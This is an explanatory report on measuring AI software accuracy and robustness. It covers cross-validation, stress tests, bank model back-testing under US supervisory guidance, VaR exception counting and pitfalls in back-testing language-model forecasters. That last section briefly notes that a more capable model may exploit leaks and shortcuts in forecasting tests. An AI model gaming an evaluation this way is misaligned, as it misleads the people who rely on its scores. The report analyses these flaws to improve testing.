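# Accuracy and robustness of AI-based software, and their validation by cross-validation and stress testing

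## What accuracy, robustness, cross-validation and stress testing each measure

Developers, buyers and regulators check the accuracy and robustness of AI-based software before they rely on it. Accuracy is how closely a system's outputs match the correct outputs, or what later happened. Robustness, in its basic sense, is how little the outputs change when the inputs change slightly. Most such software is built around a model, a rule for turning inputs into outputs that an algorithm has fitted to a collection of examples called the training data. Good results on those examples are only weak evidence of how the system will perform on other inputs, so developers have to measure its performance on inputs that were not used in the fitting.

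Cross-validation and stress testing are two ways to validate the accuracy and robustness of AI-based software. In cross-validation, the developer repeatedly sets aside part of the data, trains the model on the rest and measures its error on the part set aside. The average of these errors is an estimate of the error on inputs that resemble the training data. In a stress test, the developer deliberately uses extreme, rare or difficult inputs to find the limits beyond which that estimate no longer holds.

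An invented example illustrates all four. A town's daily electricity demand, in megawatts, is exactly 50 + 2T, where T is the day's temperature in degrees Celsius. The utility's forecaster does not know this formula. She has records of 31 days, one at each whole degree from 0 to 30, and a crude model that predicts a new day's demand from the recorded day with the nearest temperature, using that day's demand unchanged. If two recorded days are equally near, the model uses the cooler one. Statisticians call this nearest-neighbour prediction, and people use it in practice, though seldom with so little data.

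### Accuracy and its metrics

Measuring accuracy requires a reference answer to compare each output with. Often a person has provided this answer in advance as a label, such as a radiologist's diagnosis for each X-ray. Sometimes a specification determines it, as tax law determines the tax due on a given income. A forecast has neither when the model runs, so the tester has to wait for the outcome or use past outcomes already on record.

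Back-testing runs a model on inputs from a past period that was not used to build it, then compares the outputs with what happened. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of what robustness means in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) mention climate simulations, which researchers check against historical climate events. Banks run back-tests as formal statistical procedures. The inputs have to be the ones that were available at the time. Using data that was revised later inflates the score, a fault that practitioners call leakage.

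Either way the tester ends up with pairs of outputs and correct answers, and a metric condenses the pairs into one number. Where the outputs are categories, the usual metric is the error rate, the share of cases the system gets wrong; accuracy in the narrow sense is one minus the error rate. Where they are quantities, a common choice is the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - y_i|,$$

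in which $f(x_i)$ is the output for the i-th input, $y_i$ the correct value and $n$ the number of cases. Suppose the forecaster back-tests her model on three spring days at 12.3, 18.8 and 27.1 degrees. The model returns 74, 88 and 104 megawatts where the town used 74.6, 87.6 and 104.2, so the errors are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and their mean is 0.4. Add one day at 33 degrees, where the model returns 110 and the town used 116, and the mean rises to 1.8. The model is the same in both cases. A back-test covers whatever weather the period happened to contain.

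Yes-or-no outputs need finer metrics than accuracy, because false warnings and missed events rarely do equal harm. Precision is the share of a system's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real events it warned about. Suppose the utility wants a warning whenever demand will exceed 115 megawatts, which happens above 32.5 degrees, and ten of the next 1,000 days are that hot. The model's largest possible output is 110, so it never issues a warning. It is right on 990 days, which makes its accuracy 99 percent, but its recall is zero and its precision is undefined because it issued no warnings.

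Which metric to favour depends on the task. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of the robustness requirement in EU law, contrasts two cases. A filter that selects videos safe for children should have high precision, because letting a harmful clip through is worse than withholding a harmless one. A shop may accept false alerts in order to catch most shoplifters, and so may care more about recall.

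### Local robustness

The definition of robustness compares a system's output with another output of the same system. A model $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$\text{for all } x': \quad |x' - x| \le e \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le t.$$

Under one definition, a network is robust at an input $x$ if its output changes by no more than $t$ for every input $x'$ within distance $e$ of $x$. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this standard robustness and compare it with several other definitions. One of them, Lipschitz robustness, replaces the fixed limit $t$ with a multiple of the distance, $L|x' - x|$, so the limit on the output change shrinks in proportion to the input change.

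The demand model's output jumps at the half-degrees. At 10.4 degrees it returns 70 megawatts, the demand of the 10-degree day, and at 10.6 it returns 72, the demand of the 11-degree day. The output changes by 2 megawatts while true demand changes by 0.4. If the forecaster's thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 degrees, the model is robust at 10.4 if she can accept an output change of 2 megawatts, but not if she can accept only 1. At exactly 10.5 degrees, no value of $L$ works, because an arbitrarily small change in temperature can change the output by 2 megawatts.

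The definition covers every $x'$ in the neighbourhood, which is more than a tester can try. If changes of up to 0.11 degrees around 10.4 are allowed, only temperatures between 10.5 and 10.51 trigger the jump. That is about a twentieth of the interval, and a tester who tries twenty random temperatures has a 39 percent chance of missing it. With hundreds of input dimensions the problem gets much worse. Casadio and colleagues trained small neural networks on 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing and on traffic signs. When they sampled small changes at random, 100 percent of the samples satisfied standard robustness, but when they used a program that checks the whole neighbourhood, the property held for 0.5 percent of the clothing pictures on an ordinarily trained network, and for none of the traffic signs. Certification methods instead compute, for a given input, a radius within which the classifier's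 answer provably stays the same; as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, accuracy at radius zero is ordinary accuracy.

The formula for local robustness does not include the correct answer, so a model can be robust and wrong. At 40 degrees the nearest recorded day is the one at 30, so the model returns 110 megawatts when true demand is 130. Its output stays at 110 between 40 and 41 degrees while true demand rises by 2 megawatts, so its error grows from 20 to 22. An accurate model's output would have to rise with demand. Casadio and colleagues argue that training should also treat robustness and accuracy separately. They say a penalty meant to promote robustness should compare the output after the change with the output before it, because a penalty that uses the true label also penalizes networks that are stable but mistaken. They add that some pictures are ambiguous enough that a small change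 ought to alter the answer.

Standards bodies define robustness more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), reserves "stability" for how much the output changes, and defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". A system can be stable without being robust in this sense, as the demand model is at 40 degrees. Testing for this kind of robustness means measuring performance on a reference dataset, then on data that represent the changed circumstances, and calculating the drop. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* finds that most current evaluations take this approach, using metrics such as accuracy, but argues that it lacks a theoretical justification. The approach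 does detect the flat line at 40 degrees, which a test of output stability would pass.

### The four choices in a robustness claim

Taken literally, "under any circumstances" is more than any model can deliver. Freiesleben and Grote point out that there are always some conditions of use under which a model's performance drops, and they define robustness as a relation that is incomplete until somebody has made four choices: what must stay stable (they call it the target), under which change (the modifier), over which range of that change (the domain), and within what tolerance. The target is robust if no change inside the domain moves it by more than the tolerance:

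$$\text{for all } m \in D: \quad d(Q,\, Q_{M=m}) \le \alpha.$$

Here $Q$ is the unmodified target, $Q_{M=m}$ is the target after setting the modifier $M$ to $m$, $D$ is the domain, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Local robustness is the case where the target is the output, the modifier is the input, the domain is everything within $e$ of $x$, and the tolerance is $t$. Whether the demand model passes depends on the forecaster's choice of target, modifier, domain and tolerance.

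| What must stay stable | Under which change | Over which inputs | Within what tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output at 10.4 degrees | An error in the temperature reading | Readings within 0.2 degrees | 1 megawatt | Fails: the output moves by 2 |
| The output at 40 degrees | An error in the temperature reading | Readings within 1 degree | 1 megawatt | Holds: the output does not move, and is 20 too low |
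| The mean absolute error | A hotter season | Days spread evenly over 30 to 40 degrees instead of 0 to 30 | 1 megawatt | Fails: the error rises from 0.5 to 10 |

In the last row the target is a performance figure, and the change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. (The 0.5 comes about because the error on a day between two whole degrees lies anywhere from 0 to 1.)

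Tamponi and colleagues build on this account and reduce it to two questions, robustness of what and robustness to what. They object that nobody can test the everyday definition, that small changes in the input should cause small changes in the output, until someone specifies which changes, which outputs and how small. ISO/IEC gives its own example of a poorly specified goal, that a network be robust to inputs unlike its training data. The same network can meet that goal fully or not at all, depending on which such inputs the tester picks.

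These choices have to depend on the intended use. According to Freiesleben and Grote, a model that supports clinical decisions needs a tighter tolerance than one that filters out e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers. Deliberate manipulation of the inputs is a serious concern for a self-driving car but hardly matters to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. This makes robustness scores hard to compare across systems, which is a drawback of the four-part account. The simpler definitions have the same drawback, though it is less visible, because somebody still has to choose $e$ and $t$.

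### Cross-validation

The demand model makes no errors on its training days, because the nearest recorded day to each one is the day itself. Developers therefore measure error on held-out data, which they have kept back from training. The forecaster has only 31 days, so keeping back ten would leave the model with about a third less training data and base the error estimate on just ten cases. Cross-validation lets the forecaster use every day for both training and testing.

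Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the standard procedure. The developer splits the data into $k$ roughly equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all folds but one, and measures the error on the fold left out. She repeats this $k$ times, so that each fold takes its turn as the test set, and averages the $k$ errors. In the notation of Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, the estimate is

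$$\widehat{L}_{\text{CV}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S_i} \ell\big(A(S_{-i})(x),\, y\big).$$

$S_i$ is the $i$-th fold, $|S_i|$ is the number of cases in it, and $S_{-i}$ is all the data outside it. $A$ is the training algorithm, so $A(S_{-i})$ is the model trained without fold $i$. The loss $\ell$ scores one output against the correct answer $y$. For demand it can be the absolute error, and for categories it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Five and ten folds are the common choices. Nachum and colleagues remark that there is still no principled method for choosing the number, and the statistical theory of the estimate remains surprisingly limited for such a popular tool.

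When $k$ equals the number of cases, each fold holds a single case, and the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Without the 17-degree day, the nearest days in the forecaster's records are those at 16 and 18 degrees, and the model is off by 2 megawatts whichever it copies. The same happens at every other temperature, including the two ends, so the leave-one-out error is exactly 2 megawatts.

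This overstates the error for new days between 0 and 30 degrees. Every such day is within half a degree of a recorded one, and the full model's mean error there is 0.5. Removing a day leaves a two-degree gap, and the model is then tested in the middle of it. The example exaggerates the effect, but cross-validation does tend to overstate the error. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that each round trains on less data than the final model will have, and accuracy generally improves with more data. The rounds also produce $k$ different models, and *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) stresses that their average error describes a way of building models rather than the one model that goes into use.

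The assumption about where new data come from should worry the forecaster more than either of these points. Held-out error estimates performance on new data "drawn from the same distribution", as Liang puts it. Every day the forecaster held out was between 0 and 30 degrees, so the held-out error of 2 doesn't measure how well the model would do on a day at 40.

She can partly address this by choosing the held-out days differently. Suppose she holds out the six hottest days together, from 25 to 30 degrees. The nearest remaining day is the one at 24 degrees, with a demand of 98 megawatts, so the errors are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, with a mean of 7. The records and method are the same as before, but the mean error is three and a half times as large because the test now requires extrapolation, which means producing outputs for inputs outside the range of the training data. Leave-one-out nearly always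 required only a guess between two neighbours.

A straight line fitted to the 31 days recovers 50 + 2T exactly and correctly predicts demand of 130 megawatts at 40 degrees. Freiesleben and Grote state that extrapolation works only if the learning procedure already encodes knowledge about the process that generates the data. The straight line encodes such knowledge, and in this town the knowledge is right. A second town could have identical records from 0 to 30 degrees, but have every air conditioner already running at 32.5 degrees, so that demand stays at 115 megawatts however hot it gets. At 40 degrees, the straight line's prediction for that town would be 15 megawatts too high, and the crude model's only 5 too low. The forecaster cannot tell from the 31 days which town she is in, however she divides them up. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat low error on data like the training data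 as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Stress tests

In this report, a stress test is a test of a model on inputs that the tester chose because they are extreme, rare or difficult. The term has other meanings elsewhere. Bank supervisors use it for an exercise that checks whether a bank's capital would survive a severe recession. Models supply the loss figures, but the exercise tests the bank. Software engineers use the term for sending a server more and more requests until it slows down or fails.

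Testing the demand model at a single temperature, 40 degrees, reveals an error of 20 megawatts. Tests at a few more temperatures show that the error grows by 2 megawatts for every degree above 30 or below 0. If the utility can tolerate an error of 5 megawatts, the model's operating range, the set of inputs for which there is evidence that it performs acceptably, runs from −2.5 to 32.5 degrees. The leave-one-out error did not indicate either limit.

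Unlike in the invented example, a real forecaster would not know the true demand at 40 degrees. If she had such days on record, she would have trained the model on them. Testers instead use older records, data from hotter places or simulations, or weaker checks that do not need the exact answer. One such check is sensitivity analysis, in which the tester changes the input slightly and measures how much the output changes. In the forecaster's model, it would show that predicted demand levels off at exactly the highest temperature on record, which most engineers would want to investigate.

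### The arithmetic of rare cases

One might hope that a large enough ordinary test set would contain extreme cases in any event and make a separate stress test unnecessary. It will contain some. Whether they make any difference to the score is another matter. Take a test set of 10,000 cases, ten of them extreme. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

$$A = 0.999\,A_{\text{typical}} + 0.001\,A_{\text{extreme}},$$

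so a model that fails all ten extreme cases scores 0.1 percentage points lower than one that passes them all. At an accuracy of about 95 percent, chance variation in which 10,000 cases the tester happened to draw has a standard error of about 0.2 points. A total failure on extreme inputs is smaller than the noise.

The choice of metric changes this somewhat. Adding ten days at 40 degrees to 9,990 days spread over 0 to 30 degrees raises the demand model's mean absolute error only from 0.5 to 0.52. The root mean square error, which ISO/IEC also lists and which squares the errors before averaging, rises from 0.58 to 0.86, and the maximum error rises from 1 to 20. But the maximum depends on a single case and doesn't show how often such cases occur. Freiesleben and Grote describe a similar contrast between robustness and estimates of uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates weight each scenario by how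 likely it is, whereas robustness counts every scenario in the domain equally, and one outlier is enough to break it.

Now suppose the model passes all ten extreme cases. If its true failure rate on such cases is $p$, and the cases are independent, the chance of ten passes in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

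$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

A model can thus pass all ten cases and still fail on a quarter of all extreme inputs. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to them. After $n$ cases without a complication, the upper limit on the complication rate is about $3/n$. The paper states this rule for more than 30 cases, and for ten it gives 30 percent, which is a little too high. If a model passes all 10,000 cases in a test set, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on its overall failure rate, but the limit for extreme inputs, based on the ten in that set, is still 26 percent.

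To bring the upper bound on the failure rate for extreme inputs below 1 percent, the model has to pass 299 of them without a failure. If one case in a thousand is extreme, a tester would have to draw around 299,000 cases from ordinary use to find that many, so it is much easier to look for extreme cases directly. But a hand-picked collection does not reflect how often such cases naturally occur, so a 3 percent failure rate on its heatwave days is not the model's failure rate on all days. A bound of 1 percent also holds for future heatwaves only if they resemble the ones the tester picked.

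## Back-testing and extreme-input tests for bank models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a day. In April 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published joint guidance on how banks should test and manage such models. The Federal Reserve issued it as letter SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance with a shorter text that omits several of the 2011 tests.

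### The tests in the 2011 guidance

The OCC (2011) told banks to use sensitivity analysis to check that small input changes kept a model's outputs within an expected range. This tests local robustness, and the bank chooses the size of the change and the tolerance. The OCC also recommended changing several inputs at once, because inputs can interact. For example, a hypothetical loan model doubles its estimate of default risk once a loan exceeds four times the borrower's income. For a loan of $197,000 and an income of $50,000, the ratio is 3.94. Raising the loan by 1 percent or lowering the income by 1 percent brings the ratio to 3.98. Making both changes brings it to 4.02, which doubles the estimate.

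The supervisors also wanted banks to test their models on extreme input values, and in scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations", to find the limits beyond which a model becomes unstable or inaccurate. They expected a bank that found such a limit to consider changing the model, relying on it less, restricting its use or developing another. If the bank kept the model, its staff had to watch for conditions that came close to the limit.

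Extreme-input tests can show that a model is wrong more easily than they can show that it is right, because the correct output is seldom known. Suppose a formula puts the yearly default rate at 1 percent when unemployment is 4 percent, and adds half a percentage point for each further point of unemployment. At 25 percent unemployment, roughly the US level in 1933, the formula returns 11.5 percent. A bank whose records start in 1995 can't tell whether that is right. At 1 percent unemployment, the formula returns −0.5 percent, which the bank can reject without any records because a default rate can't be negative.

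Back-tests have correct answers, because they compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes. The supervisors define back-testing in the usual way but also require the intervals between observations to match the model's forecast horizon. When outcomes fall outside the range the model predicted, the bank has to find out whether the model leaves out something important or the miss was due to chance. The supervisors add that results on holdout samples (held-out data) are an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing.

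### Why held-out data cannot replace a back-test

The supervisors did not state the reason, but it follows from their definition. A back-test uses data from a different period than the training data, whereas a holdout sample usually comes from the same period.

Suppose a bank made 100,000 mortgages between 2003 and 2006. It fits a default model to 80,000 of them, chosen at random, and holds out the other 20,000. House prices rose throughout those years, so borrowers in trouble could sell their homes and repay, and only 1 percent defaulted. The model predicts that 1 percent of the held-out loans will default, and 1 percent did. With 20,000 loans, the standard error of that rate is 0.07 percentage points. In 2007 house prices start to fall, and 4 percent of the new borrowers default. A larger holdout sample would not have helped, because it would only have measured the default rate under rising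 prices more precisely.

A random split also lets the model learn from loans that the bank made after the ones it is tested on. The model may use the outcomes of loans from 2006 to predict the outcome of a 2004 loan, but it never has such later information in real use. This is a form of leakage, which can also make cross-validation results unreliable.

Back-tests can be slow because they must cover the model's full forecast horizon. A model of losses over five years needs five years of outcomes. For such models, the OCC asked banks to track early-warning measures and evaluate shorter periods in the meantime, and still run the full back-test.

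A later period is a harder test only if something in it has changed. If the bank had fitted its model to loans from 2003 and 2004 and back-tested it on loans from 2005 and 2006, the model would have passed, because prices were still rising. The OCC warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in calm periods, when the data "may not fully reflect more stressed conditions". Extreme-input tests are meant to cover those conditions.

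### Counting exceptions to value-at-risk

The OCC's example of a back-test concerns value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1 percent. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more.

One way to calculate it is historical simulation. In the version described by Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, the bank ranks its past 500 daily returns and takes the fifth worst. A day on which the loss is larger than the VaR is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If exceptions are independent of one another, the probability of exactly $x$ of them is

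$$P(x) = \binom{250}{x}\, 0.01^{x}\, 0.99^{250-x}.$$

An accurate model therefore has no exceptions at all in 8.1 percent of years, and five or more in 10.8 percent.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, made this count part of its capital rules in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Supervisors sort banks into three zones by their number of exceptions over 250 days, and multiply the capital requirement from each bank's own models by a factor that depends on the zone. The committee's *Internal models approach* gives the current zones and factors, and its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities in the table. The faulty model in the last column has exceptions on 3 percent of days instead of 1 percent.

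| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

Older descriptions, including Lopez's, give multipliers from 3 to 4. The Committee has since switched the capital calculation to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, but banks still back-test VaR.

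The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off works well. A supervisor who rejected every model with seven or more exceptions would reject an accurate one in 1.4 percent of years but accept the faulty one in 37.5 percent. If she lowered the cut-off to five, she would reject the accurate model in 10.8 percent of years and accept the faulty one in 12.8 percent. In the amber zone, the supervisor can ask the bank for more information before deciding.

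Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal significance test. It compares the probability of the observed record under two assumptions: that the true exception rate is the observed one, $\hat p = x/250$, and that it is 1 percent. The statistic is

$$LR = 2\left[\ln\left(\hat p^{\,x}(1-\hat p)^{250-x}\right) - \ln\left(0.01^{x}\, 0.99^{250-x}\right)\right].$$

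It is zero when the observed rate is exactly 1 percent and grows as the rate moves away from 1 percent in either direction. In large samples an accurate model exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so a tester who accepts that risk of a false alarm rejects the model above 3.84. With seven exceptions $\hat p$ is 0.028, and

$$LR = 2\left[7 \ln\frac{0.028}{0.01} + 243 \ln\frac{0.972}{0.99}\right] = 2\,(7.21 - 4.46) \approx 5.5.$$

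The model fails. With six exceptions the statistic is 3.56, and it passes.

A year is a small sample for this test. Campbell (2005) points out in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* that the formula contains the logarithm of zero when there are no exceptions. If $0^0$ is taken as 1, the statistic is 5.03, and the test rejects the model as too cautious. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1 percent of years and seven or more in 1.4 percent, so the test wrongly rejects it in 9.5 percent of years, nearly double the intended 5 percent.

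Missed faults are the larger problem. If a bank has a 3 percent chance each day of losing more than its reported 1 percent VaR, a year of data gives only a 65 percent chance of detecting the fault, according to Kupiec's calculations, which Campbell reports. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90 percent, but by then the bank has held too little capital for two years. Its capital charge is 20 percent too small if its returns follow a normal distribution. The shortfall is bigger if large losses are more common than in a normal distribution, reaching 27 percent in Campbell's example.

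### Size and clustering of exceptions

If VaR is $10 million, a count of exceptions treats losses of $11 million and $60 million alike. Lopez suggested giving each exception a score of one plus the square of the excess loss. Measured in millions, the two losses score 2 and 2,501. An accurate model has an expected count of 2.5, but its expected total under Lopez's score depends on the distribution of the bank's returns, which nobody knows. He proposed estimating that distribution from the 250 days and simulating the score, and he conceded that this requires strong assumptions.

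The count also does not show when the exceptions occur. If a model is accurate, an exception today should not make another tomorrow more likely. When exceptions come in runs, the model is adjusting too slowly to a change in the market. A bank may also find it harder to survive several large losses in a row than the same losses spread over a year.

Campbell describes a test for this that compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. Suppose a bank has four exceptions in a year, all on consecutive days. Four is in the green zone, and Kupiec's statistic is only 0.77. But an exception followed three of the four exceptions and only one of the 245 ordinary days. The likelihood-ratio statistic for independence is about 23.5, with the same critical value of 3.84. The test only compares neighbouring days, so it would not detect exceptions that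 came every other day. Other tests use the time between exceptions.

Lopez checked how well these methods work by simulating returns whose volatility rises after large movements, as it does in real markets. Historical simulation over 500 days is a poor model of such returns because it adapts slowly. After a year of data, the counting test rejected it in only 23.2 percent of 1,000 simulations, and a joint test of count and independence rejected it in 33.1 percent. The score that includes the size of losses ranked it below the true model in 51.5 percent of simulations, and the score based on the count alone did so in 38.0 percent.

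### UBS in 2007 and the use of stress scenarios

In the third quarter of 2007, as the market for US subprime mortgages collapsed, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99 percent level. FX Markets reported in *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* that these were the bank's first since 1998. Credit Suisse had seven that quarter, after two in the first half of the year. An accurate model would average 0.6 exceptions a quarter. UBS's 16 were enough to put a bank in the red zone for the whole year, with a Kupiec statistic of at least 33.

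From the start of 1999 to the middle of 2007, an accurate model would have produced about 21 exceptions over some 2,100 trading days, but UBS had none. If exceptions were independent, an accurate model would have had about a one in two billion chance of producing that result. The VaR figures were therefore already inaccurate, but too cautious. A risk manager looking at this record in June 2007 could reasonably have concluded that the bank was overestimating its risk. The Basel zones impose no penalty for too few exceptions.

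Fee income may also explain such a clean record. It can make trading results look better than the positions alone would, and the Basel Committee notes that this can hide faults in a risk model. Banks now have to exclude fees. They must also count exceptions twice, once with the actual trading result and once with the result they would have had if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged, and the larger count determines their zone.

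The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (SFBC) investigated the write-downs that UBS took on US debt securities in 2007. It asked, among other things, why the bank had recognised the extent of its subprime exposure only in August 2007 (SFBC, *UBS Subprime Report*, 2008).

VaR can miss such an exposure. Suppose a hypothetical bank holds $10 billion of mortgage securities, and their price fell by 0.1 percent on the fifth-worst of the past 500 days. Historical simulation gives a VaR of $10 million, and the back-test is satisfactory as long as the market stays calm. But a single multiplication shows that the bank would lose $2 billion, or 200 times VaR, if the price fell by 20 percent. A stricter percentile would not help much, because historical simulation never returns a loss larger than the worst one in its window. The OCC made a similar point in 2011 when it said that an extreme point on a modelled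 distribution may not be conservative if the distribution itself is wrong.

This scenario tests the bank's holdings. The analyst can turn it into a stress test of the model by feeding the model a run of bad days and watching how VaR responds. After four days of very large losses, the fifth-worst day in the window is still from the calm period, so VaR hardly moves until after the fifth day of such losses, when it jumps. The model will therefore have at least five exceptions in a row if a crash lasts that long, and the analyst can discover this before a crash happens.

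Scenarios come without probabilities, so a manager can dismiss a 20 percent fall as far-fetched, and a bank that dislikes the result can choose a milder scenario. Supervisors can prevent that choice by prescribing the scenario, though the next crisis may not resemble it. For correlation trading, in which the value of a position depends on how far borrowers default together, the Basel Committee (2020) lists historical reference periods that include 8 September to 5 December 2008, the months around the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

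### The 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the new guidance jointly, as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. Comparing the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* shows the main differences for testing.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small input changes | Sensitivity analysis where appropriate, including several inputs at once | No mention |
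| Extreme values | Tests to find the limits of the model | No mention |
| Held-out data | Part of development, but no substitute for back-testing | "Out-of-sample" testing as one option |
| Later periods | Back-testing, with advice on clustered VaR exceptions | "Out-of-time" testing and back-testing as options |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |

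In the 2026 guidance, supervisors still include comparing outputs with real outcomes as a component of validation, and they still describe validation as a way to identify a model's limitations. The guidance no longer includes advice on how to find those limitations when past outcomes don't reveal them. The tone has also changed. The 2011 text repeatedly uses "should" to describe what banks are expected to do, while the 2026 text uses the word only in a footnote about tools that the guidance does not cover.

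The agencies say that the guidance is not enforceable and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to AI models in general but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and announces a request for information on how banks use AI.

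The law firm Davis Polk calls the new approach "more principles-based". The agencies argue that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another with different risks. There is some evidence that banks had treated the old guidance as a checklist. In 2025 the OCC had to explain to small banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. A fixed list of tests can also become outdated. For example, changing one input at a time is much less informative for a model with thousands of interacting inputs than for a loan formula with six.

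The old text, however, was already flexible. It called for sensitivity analysis "where appropriate" and told banks to fit their tests to the type of model. The tests dropped from the text are also the ones a bank has least reason to run unprompted. An extreme-input test costs money now, and in a calm year nothing in the data suggests that it is needed. The 2011 guidance warned that staff who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An analyst who wants to test a profitable model at extreme values can no longer cite a sentence from the supervisors and has to persuade her colleagues that the test belongs under "limitations".

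Banks seem more likely to drop extreme-input tests than back-tests. Under the Basel standards, a bank that calculates its market-risk capital with its own models has to back-test VaR whatever the guidance recommends. Fewer rules protect the testing of other models, and the OCC's bulletin also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Banks can still run the old tests, and many have probably written them into their own policies. Until markets fall, it will be hard to tell whether banks have kept the tests.

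### Back-testing language models

Researchers also back-test language models, one of the kinds of AI that the new bank guidance leaves out. They ask a model for the probability of an event, such as an election result, and compare its forecasts with what happened. The cleanest method is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. Most researchers therefore ask about past events as if they had not happened yet. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that many such tests leak the answers to the model, and that claims of human-level forecasting therefore deserve caution.

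A bank can run its VaR model on prices up to June 2007 and be sure that the model has no information about August. Developers of a language model usually state a cutoff date after which it should have no information, but Paleka and colleagues found that this date is unreliable. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this is not proof, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model may have guessed. They advise testing only on events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release.

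Many forecasting systems also search the web, with a filter that is supposed to exclude later pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results on US politics, although the date became associated with politics only when rioters stormed the Capitol in 2021. Some pages carry the wrong date or have later additions. Even when every page is old, the search engine's ranking reflects what later became important. Financial back-tests have a similar problem with revised data. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer contain the original figures.

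The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose a researcher collects questions that were asked before 2023 and resolved by January 2024. One of them is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be "yes", because "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036. A model can therefore infer the answer from how the questions were chosen, without any information about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one data set and at least 10 percent in another. They propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

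Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such data set, even weak classifiers answered over 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts in their wording. Paleka and colleagues estimate, in what they call a subjective judgment, that more than 90 percent of the data set's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

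Clustering matters here as it does for VaR. A test with 100 questions that all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins an election contains only one independent event. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who honestly answers 50 percent throughout scores 0.25. One who answers as if one candidate were certain to win scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Her expected score of 0.5 is worse, but half the time she gets a perfect score and ranks first.

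These faults lie in the tests, so a more capable model does not remove them and may be better at exploiting them. Some checks avoid the problem because they don't require outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a later paper on language model forecasters, cites work on whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. If a model gives a 40 percent chance that a law passes by June and a 30 percent chance that it passes by December, at least one forecast must be wrong, and testers can detect this before the outcome is known. As with local robustness, passing is weaker evidence than failing. A model that answers 30 percent for June and 40 percent for December is consistent, but both figures may still be far too low.

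## Cross-validation of forest biomass maps

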